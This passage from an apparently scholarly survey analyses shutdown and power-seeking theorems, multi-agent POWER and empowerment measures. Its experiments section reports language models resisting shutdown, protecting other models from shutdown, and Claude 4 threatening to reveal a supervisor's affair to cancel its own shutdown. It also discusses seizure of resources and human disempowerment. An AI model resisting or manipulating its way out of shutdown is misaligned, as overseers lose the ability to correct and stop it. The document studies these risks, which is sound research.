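Thorstad uses this possibility to challenge the theorems. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems then imply that most reward functions favour going there.

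Thorstad sees two possible replies. One is to accept the result, in which case designers could remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. The other is that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply, but argues that it abandons the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

The figures for four rooms and 16 shutdown states show how much depends on the agent's goals and control. They assume uniform rewards that last forever:

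| Shutdown states | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| The agent picks one and values each independently | 80% |
| The agent values all 16 alike | 20% |
| Chance picks one, and the agent values each independently | 7% |

In the last row, shutting down is worth the average of 16 rewards, which is rarely higher than the best of four. As with Pac-Man's game-over variants, extra states make shutdown attractive only if the agent can choose among them and cares which one it gets.

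Under the second reply, we no longer count states, but we can still count the results that goals distinguish. We then have to treat the rooms the same way. If the agent also valued all four rooms alike, shutdown would be best half the time. Thorstad is right that the shape of the model can't settle the matter. As in the dispute about action logs, the answer depends on which differences matter to the agent's goals.

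### Shutting down later

So far the agent has had one chance to shut down. Suppose it can still shut down after entering a room, and waiting carries no penalty. Then anything it could get by shutting down now, it could also get later, so staying on is never worse, whatever its goal. With four rooms and one shutdown state, staying on is strictly better 80% of the time, and shutting down immediately is equally good the other 20%.

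A tiny penalty for waiting breaks those ties, and the agent then shuts down at once about 20% of the time, as before. A goal can also penalize waiting. If the agent values stopping when asked, stopping an hour later is a different and worse result.

When an agent has several chances to shut down, one after another, its probability of avoiding them all depends on whether they lead to the same final state. For example, an agent in a corridor might pass ten exits before reaching two rooms at the far end, and at each exit it can leave for good or carry on. If the exits lead to ten different final states, there are 12 final states in all, and the agent reaches one of the rooms with probability 2/12, or about 17%. If every exit leads to the same shutdown state, there are only three final states, and the probability is 2/3.

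We can't find the second figure by treating each exit as a separate choice between shutdown and two rooms. Multiplying 2/3 by itself ten times gives less than 2%, because it counts the same shutdown state ten times. At each of the first nine exits, an agent that wants to shut down loses nothing by carrying on, since it can use a later exit. Only the last exit forces it to decide. For the ten different final states, multiplying does work if each step takes account of everything still ahead:

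11/12 × 10/11 × … × 2/3 = 2/12.

A shutdown state that can be reached by many routes therefore counts once, if the agent doesn't care how it got there. If the agent collects rewards along the corridor or cares which exit it used, the ten routes count as different results again. An agent with no preference for survival may also decline nine requests to shut down because it expects a tenth.

### Copying the result of shutdown

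In all these examples, an agent can reach the shutdown outcome only by shutting down. Tarsney instead treats shutdown as leaving the agent with one strategy, doing nothing, and so with one lottery over what happens in the world. With some idealization, Tarsney argues, an agent that survives could produce the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival then offers more power by inclusion, since its options include the only one left after shutdown, and no goal favours shutdown.

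Survival usually offers more power by interiority too. Suppose that without the agent, the world would end in outcome A with probability 50%, B with 30% and C with 20%. A running agent can leave these chances alone or move up to ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. Unless it is indifferent between all three outcomes, it can do better than the original lottery, so it prefers to survive. Some agents don't prefer survival if the shutdown lottery is on the edge of the set of lotteries a running agent can bring about. For example, if shutdown guarantees A and a running agent can bring about any outcome, agents that like A best lose nothing by shutting down. They make up a third of random agents when no two outcomes have equal value.

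The most obvious weakness is that even an idle machine uses electricity and occupies hardware, but copying only requires the agent to be able to cancel any effect it has. If running the machine moves one percentage point of probability from A to C, an agent that can move ten points can move it back. An agent with less control might not be able to.

Goals about the agent itself are harder to accommodate. Someone who wants the machine to be off, or to obey, cares about the difference between shutdown and idleness. If the final outcomes include whether the agent is off, an agent that stays on can't produce the same outcome as one that shuts down, so inclusion no longer applies. Tarsney's finding that nearly all goals favor survival is compatible with the 1/(k + 1) chance of choosing shutdown, because the finding concerns goals about the rest of the world, while the 1/(k + 1) figure allows goals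 to reward shutdown itself.

### Pressing the button

Agents often can't choose between running and shutdown directly, but can make one of them more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a theorem about such cases by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The agent can try to prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, leave the button alone or try to press it. Let x be the chance that the button ends up pressed, u the value of what follows if it doesn't, and v the value if it does. Each choice is then worth

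u − x(u − v).

The agent prefers the choice with the lowest x if u is greater than v, and the one with the highest x if v is greater. Preventing the press is worth a loss of c whenever the reduction in x, multiplied by u − v, is greater than c. Counting options matters only for estimating how many goals make u greater than v.

The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. For example, suppose shutdown is worth 0, running is normally worth 10 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, running is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises the chance to 5%, running is worth about −40, and the agent should stop. The agent may also prefer to respect human wishes for their own sake.

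The first objection works only if the catastrophe is bad by the agent's own values. Random goals don't guarantee this, so this dispute also depends on what training produces. Thorstad argues that a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, and that it may likewise learn from familiar cases to honour shutdown requests in unfamiliar ones.

One proposed remedy is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length and to choose randomly among the available lengths, so that they don't compare running with stopping. If one short and one long history are available, such an agent picks the short one half the time, however many results the long one makes possible. Thorstad objects to how much the agent would lose. An agent that could collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one would average 50.5, and the loss grows without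 limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Turner and colleagues go beyond what their theorems prove when they suggest that far-sighted agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, and conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad calls this premise shifting. If an agent already has goals that would disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown is a reason to doubt that people could simply switch it off, but it is not a reason to expect agents to have such goals.

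The four-room example supports the objection. Suppose entering one room disempowers people and the other three are harmless. An agent with random rewards avoids shutdown 80% of the time but chooses the harmful room only 20% of the time, as often as it chooses shutdown. Estimating the danger also requires counting how many of the attractive results involve harm, and the shutdown theorems don't give that number.

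Thorstad considers whether the desire to keep options open could supply the missing step. An agent might take resources to widen its choices, or to stop people from narrowing them. He replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people might also close options, since the agent would have fewer other agents to interact with. He adds that an agent may not value its options enough to cause a catastrophe.

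The gap is smaller when the people who would lose power are the ones who control the off switch. Preventing them from using it takes away some of their control, but only over one machine. The argument supports a conclusion about the permanent disempowerment of humanity only if keeping the machine running requires much more than keeping them from using the switch.

### Experiments with language models

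Several experiments have put language models in a position to resist shutdown. In the study that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

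An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will too, but he denies that this is strong evidence about situations where carrying on would cause a catastrophe. The experiment involved one task and no serious harm, most of the resistance that remained after the first instruction came from a single model, and clearer instructions removed it. These are good reasons not to read the results as evidence of a general drive to survive. They are less reassuring about accidents, because an operator may not know in advance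 which instruction needs to be clearer.

A newer test covers many more tasks. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents doing software work. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. The rates of non-compliance were:

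| Collection | All seven models | Highest single model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers) | 1.4% | 6.1% |

Doubt about who sent the request explains part of this. It was the most common stated reason on Terminal-Bench, at 39% of non-compliant responses. In an earlier run without signatures, the highest rate there was 47.5%. But doubt can't explain everything, since 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Other stated reasons were that the task came first or was nearly finished. In some cases the model postponed shutdown, which does no harm if only the final result matters but is not what the operator asked for.

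Almost every measure in the first table falls at shutdown, so the fact that a model resists shutdown can't favour one of these measures over another. The exceptions are the raw counts of action sequences and policies, which give no reason to resist. The pattern of resistance might be more informative. If models were protecting a wide range of future results, we might expect them to resist most at the start of a task. Cancelling the task should make little difference to their resistance, because they could still do other things.

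Biyani and colleagues instead found that cancellation produced the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three collections. On SWE-bench, the rate rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench it peaked in the middle, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. The low rate after cancellation and the rise on SWE-bench suggest that non-compliance has more to do with finishing a particular job than with keeping options open. This is only a rough test, because position in a recording doesn't measure how much work remains, and a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behavior.

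Models sometimes also act to protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported University of California research in which models did this more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. Counting an agent's own options doesn't predict this behaviour unless the other model is useful to the agent. The researchers suggested the models might be imitating human concern for others.

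A better test would change one count at a time. Experimenters could keep the task fixed while adding commands that do nothing, results that only a running agent can reach, or different ways to stop. With four results from running and one way to stop, stopping would be best for 20% of random goals. With four ways to stop, it would be best for 50%. But if the experimenters told the model how much each result was worth, they would mostly learn whether it could pick the largest number. The counts are about goals that nobody has specified, so the test would need models whose goals came from training.

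Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in the model's instructions, and they recommend studying models that acquired misaligned goals in training. They also point out that a model would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment closer to that case. Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

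## Other agents who respond

Unlike a coin, a person who knows the agent's plan can act on it. Counting an agent's options therefore requires an assumption about what others will do, even in a world without chance. In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin showing heads or tails, and the coins either match or differ. The agent always has two moves, but what it can bring about depends on the other player:

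| Other player | Best chance of a match | Best chance of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows heads, and the agent knows it | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sees the agent's coin, then makes sure the two differ | 0 | 1 |
| Puts a coin down first, in the agent's view | 1 | 1 |

The agent can secure either result if it knows the other player's fixed move or if it moves second. Against a fair toss, it has no control over the result, because both of its moves give the same odds. It also has no control against a player who always makes the coins differ, since a mismatch is then certain.

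We can turn the live panel into a similar game by letting someone place the coin by hand instead of tossing it. Suppose this person has read the agent's policy and wants to keep the agent away from place A. If the agent sees the coin before it presses a button, the policy "left on heads, right on tails" leads to A whichever way the coin lies, so reading the policy doesn't help the person. If the agent has to press first, the person can place the coin so that the agent ends in B.

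In a game where two players each show heads or tails without seeing the other's move, an agent may want a match while its opponent wants a mismatch. If the agent always shows heads and the opponent knows this, the agent can never get a match. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose, it has a 1/2 chance of a match whatever the opponent does. Randomizing can therefore help against an opponent, even though it can't help in a known world without chance.

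### Guarantees and replies

Social choice theory, which studies how individual choices combine into a collective result, has two definitions of when an agent is "effective" for a set of results. An agent is α-effective if it has one strategy that leads to a result in the set whatever the others do. It is β-effective if, for every strategy the others might adopt, it has some reply that leads to a result in the set.

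In matching pennies without randomizing, the agent is β-effective for a match and for a mismatch, because it could secure either one if it knew the other player's move. It is α-effective for neither, because it can't guarantee either one without knowing that move. Counting the results the agent can reach in reply therefore gives two, while counting those it can guarantee gives none. We need the second count to tell whether an agent could do something even if everyone tried to stop it.

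Game theorists draw a related distinction when players move repeatedly. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Open-loop equilibria allow only action sequences fixed in advance, while closed-loop equilibria let players react to what others have done. Suppose a shop owner can build a larger shop before a rival decides whether to open next door. The payoffs, with the owner's first, are:

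| Owner's choice | Rival opens | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the small shop | 2, 1 | 6, 0 |
| Build a larger one | 1, −1 | 4, 0 |

If both fix their choices in advance, the owner does better with the small shop whatever the rival does. The rival therefore opens and the owner gets 2. If the rival can see the building and react, the larger shop keeps the rival out and the owner gets 4. The only reason to build the larger shop is its effect on the rival's choice, which an open-loop analysis leaves out.

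Fudenberg and Levine (1988), in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, studied when the simpler open-loop equilibria are good approximations to closed-loop ones. When one small player among thousands changes its behaviour, the others notice almost nothing and so have little to react to. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent powerful enough to threaten everyone else, because the others would have strong reasons to react to it.

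### POWER in a game

Turner first tried to extend POWER to several agents by assuming that everyone else would do their worst to the agent, whatever its goal. He decided this wasn't quite right. Stavrianos (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, instead takes the other players' strategies as given. Each player has a private goal drawn from a known distribution, and all players move at once. A player's POWER is

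E[max over a of E(u | a, σ)],

where a is the player's action, u is the player's payoff and σ is the others' strategies. The inner average covers the others' possible goals and moves, and the outer one covers the player's own possible goals.

The main theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The sum of their POWER is then at least that total, and it equals the total exactly when their strategies form an equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose the agent gets 1 for a match and the rival gets 1 for a mismatch, so the total is always 1:

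| Agent's strategy | Rival's strategy | Agent's POWER | Rival's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fair toss | Always heads | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Fair toss | Fair toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When the agent switches from heads to a fair toss, its POWER stays the same, but the rival can no longer predict its play and exploit it. Stavrianos concludes that as players get better, POWER becomes scarcer, and a player who gains it tends to reduce another's.

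A commenter found it obvious that stronger play leaves opponents less room. Turner replied that he had expected the sum to be constant for every set of strategies, and had not believed the theorem at first. The commenter also pointed out that calculating anyone's POWER now requires first working out what the other players will do. This seriously limits POWER's use for predicting behaviour, because the other players' behaviour is part of what needs predicting.

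The theorem also covers only players whose interests are completely opposed. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), places such games at one end of a scale and games in which everyone has the same payoffs at the other. How much POWER players with identical goals have depends on whether they coordinate, so Stavrianos's suspicion that each would have as much as if the others did exactly what they wanted does not always hold. In a game where both players want their coins to match, each has POWER 1 if both always show heads. Each has only 1/2 if both toss fair coins, which is also an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing alone.

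Tarsney gives an example in which nobody's power comes at anyone else's expense. A group is ordering pizza. Everyone likes mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each person has absolute power in Tarsney's sense, because each could bring about any order with certainty. But this power depends on the others' willingness to defer. Nobody is α-effective for any particular pizza, since the others could in principle object. Two people who insisted on different toppings couldn't both succeed. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer, but leaves open exactly when seeking power means disempowering others.

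### When fewer options are better

The simplest argument for keeping options open was that the best option in a set is still available when more are added. This assumes that adding options doesn't change what the existing ones are worth, which can fail when other agents respond. Turner mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who convincingly tears off the steering wheel gives up the option of swerving, and this can force the other to give way.

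Suppose an agent playing chicken gets 3 if only the other driver swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 if only the agent swerves and 0 if they crash. The other driver chooses first, and the agent sees the choice. If the agent has a steering wheel, it would swerve to avoid a crash, so the other driver goes straight and the agent gets 1. If the agent has already thrown its wheel away, the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash, and the agent gets 3. The agent therefore does better with one option than with two. Moving second is also a disadvantage in this game, although it is the best position in matching pennies.

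Turner set aside the power an agent can gain by giving up an option as outside the project's scope. This power is an exception to the argument from open options, but it requires that others see the agent give up the option and believe the agent can't get it back. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who secretly throws away the steering wheel will probably crash, because the other driver doesn't know that they have to swerve.

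### Two agents in a maze

When a game has many steps, each agent's best policy depends on the other's, and there may be several equilibria with different values. POWER then has no unique value. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid choosing an equilibrium by training two agents one after the other. The experiments came from the company Gladstone AI, which later released its software as POWERplay. They follow four steps:

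- A "human" agent learns the best policy for each of many random goals, while the AI agent moves at random.
- The experimenters freeze the human's policies.
- The AI learns the best policy for each of its own random goals against those frozen policies.
- Each agent's POWER is its average value when the AI's new policies meet the human's old ones.

The AI therefore responds to the human, but the human never responds to the AI. Harris and simonsdsuo justify this by assuming that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that people would seem to stand still by comparison. The human's POWER then measures how well it can do by keeping its old policy in a world the AI has changed, which may be worse than it could do by adapting.

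The main experiment used a maze with 31 open squares, which gives 961 combinations of positions for the human and the AI. Each agent's goal gives every combination an independent reward between 0 and 1, and the two agents' goals are unrelated. One comparison keeps the human on the same square and places the AI either in a corridor beside it or at a junction, where the AI has more moves. With a discount rate of 0.1, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in the corridor and 0.653 when the AI is at the junction.

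At first the agents could share a square. When a new rule prevented this, the AI in the corridor blocked the human's way, and the human's POWER fell to 0.640, compared with 0.651 when the AI was at the junction. Across all the permitted combinations of positions, the correlations between the two agents' POWER were:

| Discount rate | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
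| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four are negative, so positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their goals are unrelated. The blocking rule weakens this tendency for short-sighted agents, since both lose by standing next to each other, but strengthens it for far-sighted agents, because the AI can trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The far-sighted AI's POWER was highest when it was two steps from being able to do this. Harris and simonsdsuo saw signs that this option appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

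In a smaller experiment on a 3 × 3 grid, the same team varied how often the two agents had identical goals. The correlation was about −0.5 when their goals were always unrelated and 1 when they were always identical. It reached zero when the agents shared a goal about 20% of the time, though mixing the goals differently could change that figure.

These results depend on rewarding each agent according to both agents' positions, which gives each a reason to care where the other is. If each cared only about its own square and they could pass through each other, nothing the AI did would affect the human. Each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation over all 961 combinations would be zero. With the blocking rule, the AI can trap the human whatever the human's goal is, but it has much less reason to do so if it doesn't care where the human is. The experiments show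 that unrelated goals can produce conflict over positions, but not how often they would if most goals were about the agent's own situation.

### Trade and seizure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model of regions and resources to answer Hall and Waser, who argued that intelligent systems would cooperate because trade is useful for most goals. In the model, an agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than taking resources by force or other means. Suppose trade with a region would yield 3 units of energy, while seizing everything would yield 10 but use up 8 to overcome resistance. The agent trades, because seizure would leave it with only 2. A stronger agent that needed only 4 units to overcome the same resistance would gain 6, so it would seize the region unless it valued the region's state enough to refrain.

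Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it is reasonable to expect trade as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The dispute is therefore mainly about relative strength. Counting the machine's options doesn't settle it, since both trade and seizure are available whether or not the machine is much more powerful.

In the model, other agents appear only as part of the rules for how a region changes, and the agent can predict the results of its actions there. Because regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, people can resist inside their own region, but they can't respond to the seizure of a neighbouring region by forming an alliance before the agent reaches them. Such reactions could make seizure harder than it is in the model. They could also give the agent a reason to disarm its neighbours early, so it isn't obvious whether including them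 would strengthen or weaken the conclusion.

### The power people keep

Heitzig and Potham's measure of how much power a machine leaves to people uses a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes and habits, whereas POWER assumes the best possible policy. The measure combines this model with the machine's policy and the expected behaviour of everyone else to calculate a person's chance of attaining each goal. Since nobody knows what the others want, the calculation averages over their possible goals.

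Suppose a person plays matching pennies with a machine and might want either a match or a mismatch. If the person always makes the best choice, empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's measure, which squares the chances before adding them, give:

| Machine's behaviour | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows heads, and the person knows it | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 bits | −1 bit |
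| Sees the person's coin and makes the two differ | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The person has no control in either of the last two cases, but the second measure ranks them differently. It favors reliability, and a machine that always forces a mismatch reliably satisfies people who want one. A higher score therefore doesn't always imply more control.

Calculating a person's chances also requires an assumption about what the person expects the machine to do. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper assumes that people expect the worst action the machine hasn't ruled out by a commitment. This avoids choosing among equilibria and gives the machine a reason to make commitments. Suppose the machine always shows heads but has never promised to. A cautious person picks at random, because the machine might defeat either move. Each goal is then achieved half the time, for a score of −1 bit. If the machine commits to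 heads, the person knows how to get either result, and the score rises to 1 bit.

The machine has increased the person's power by giving up an option, much like the driver who throws away the steering wheel, but here the other player benefits. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the worst-case assumption because it creates this incentive, not because it is realistic. Their 2026 paper instead takes a model of human behaviour as given, in which people respond to the machine's past actions but not to its policy, which they can't observe.

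### A chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this kind of measure to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is the information that the sequence of states gives an observer about which goal a person was pursuing. For one person and one machine whose policy doesn't depend on the person's goal, they prove that

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

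The directed information is what the person's actual behaviour sends from actions to states. Empowerment is the closed-loop kind, measured over the full record of states. The floor is a number calculated from Heitzig and Potham's measure, and it rises as people become better able to attain their goals. The proof has three parts:

- The person's actual behaviour is one of the ways of acting that empowerment maximizes over, so it can't carry more information than the maximum.
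- The goal can affect events only through the person's actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than those actions convey.
- If no run can satisfy two goals, an observer can guess the goal by checking which one was satisfied. This guess is right at least as often as people succeed. Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains, turns that success rate into a minimum for goal revelation.

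For example, suppose a person is equally likely to have any of four goals and would attain each one 90% of the time. Identifying the goal exactly would take 2 bits. Without the extra weight on reliability, goal revelation and empowerment must both be at least about 1.37 bits.

None of these guarantees holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with two kinds of environment. In the first, a person wants to reach one of four rooms within three steps. A machine can either unlock the rooms or switch on a board of seven toggles that has no effect on them. With the board on, the person can flip one of the seven toggles or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories and empowerment of 9 bits. With the rooms unlocked, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 histories and about 3.70 bits. A machine that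 maximized the person's empowerment would switch on the board and leave every goal unattainable.

As with the action log, the toggles get as much weight as anything the person might care about. Adding more toggles and steps can make the gap arbitrarily large.

The other example shows that goal revelation can be high when people never get what they want. A person has two possible goals. An interface gives the intended result 90% of the time and a recognizable failure the rest of the time, so the history reveals 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone swaps the interface's two outputs and the person keeps using it in the same way, each result still identifies the goal, and revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person's chance of success falls from 90% to zero, and so does the floor.

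The loss depends on the person not adapting. Someone who noticed the swap could press the opposite button and succeed 90% of the time again. Empowerment is the same for both interfaces, so it is a reasonable measure of what the person could learn to do but a poor measure of what they achieve now. A machine that keeps changing the interface could prevent the person from ever adapting.

To see how closely the measures agree in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. From each state, the person chose once among eight actions, which led to five outcomes with randomly generated probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The averages were:

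| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.585 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 bits |
| Floor | 0.274 bits |

The directed information equalled goal revelation because the simulated person never randomized. The same state scored highest on empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. With 50 states, two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time, so the coin flip to which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this is too high a baseline. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. As the paper acknowledges, these simulations favour agreement, since they contain no irrelevant toggles or swapped outputs.

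The paper also derives a second floor that allows goals to overlap and that one can estimate from records of a system in use. It needs only the share of users who attain their goal and the average number of goals that each run satisfies. Suppose there are ten possible goals, a typical run satisfies two of them, and 80% of users get what they wanted. Chance alone would satisfy 20%. The floor is then

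0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits.

The floor would be zero if only 20% of users succeeded, but it would rise to 0.32 bits if none did, because consistent failure also carries information about what people wanted. Anyone monitoring the system therefore has to check that users do better than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the figure only for monitoring, since rewarding a system for a high score would corrupt the measurement.

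### Bystanders

The chain covers only one person, and helping one person can harm another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied this in work first posted in 2025 and now titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the randomly generated environments.

An assistant can reduce a bystander's options without having a hostile goal. Suppose a user and a bystander can each reach four rooms while a box sits in their shared hall. If the assistant pushes the box into the bystander's doorway, the user can reach eight rooms and the bystander only one. The user's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3, so an assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment pushes the box. Maximizing the sum of the two people's room counts wouldn't protect the bystander either, because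 the sum rises from eight to nine.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have least. If Iₕ is person h's power in bits, one version of their formula is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−Iₕ), summed over all people h.

P is 1 with the box in the hall and about −0.17 with it in the bystander's doorway, so the assistant leaves the box in the hall. P is always lower than the power of the least powerful person, so no gain for the user could make up for leaving the bystander with a single room.

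This protects only the people the designers include in the sum, and it depends on which goals the designers attribute to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a machine trained to maximize people's ability to attain a list of goals could exploit the choice of list.
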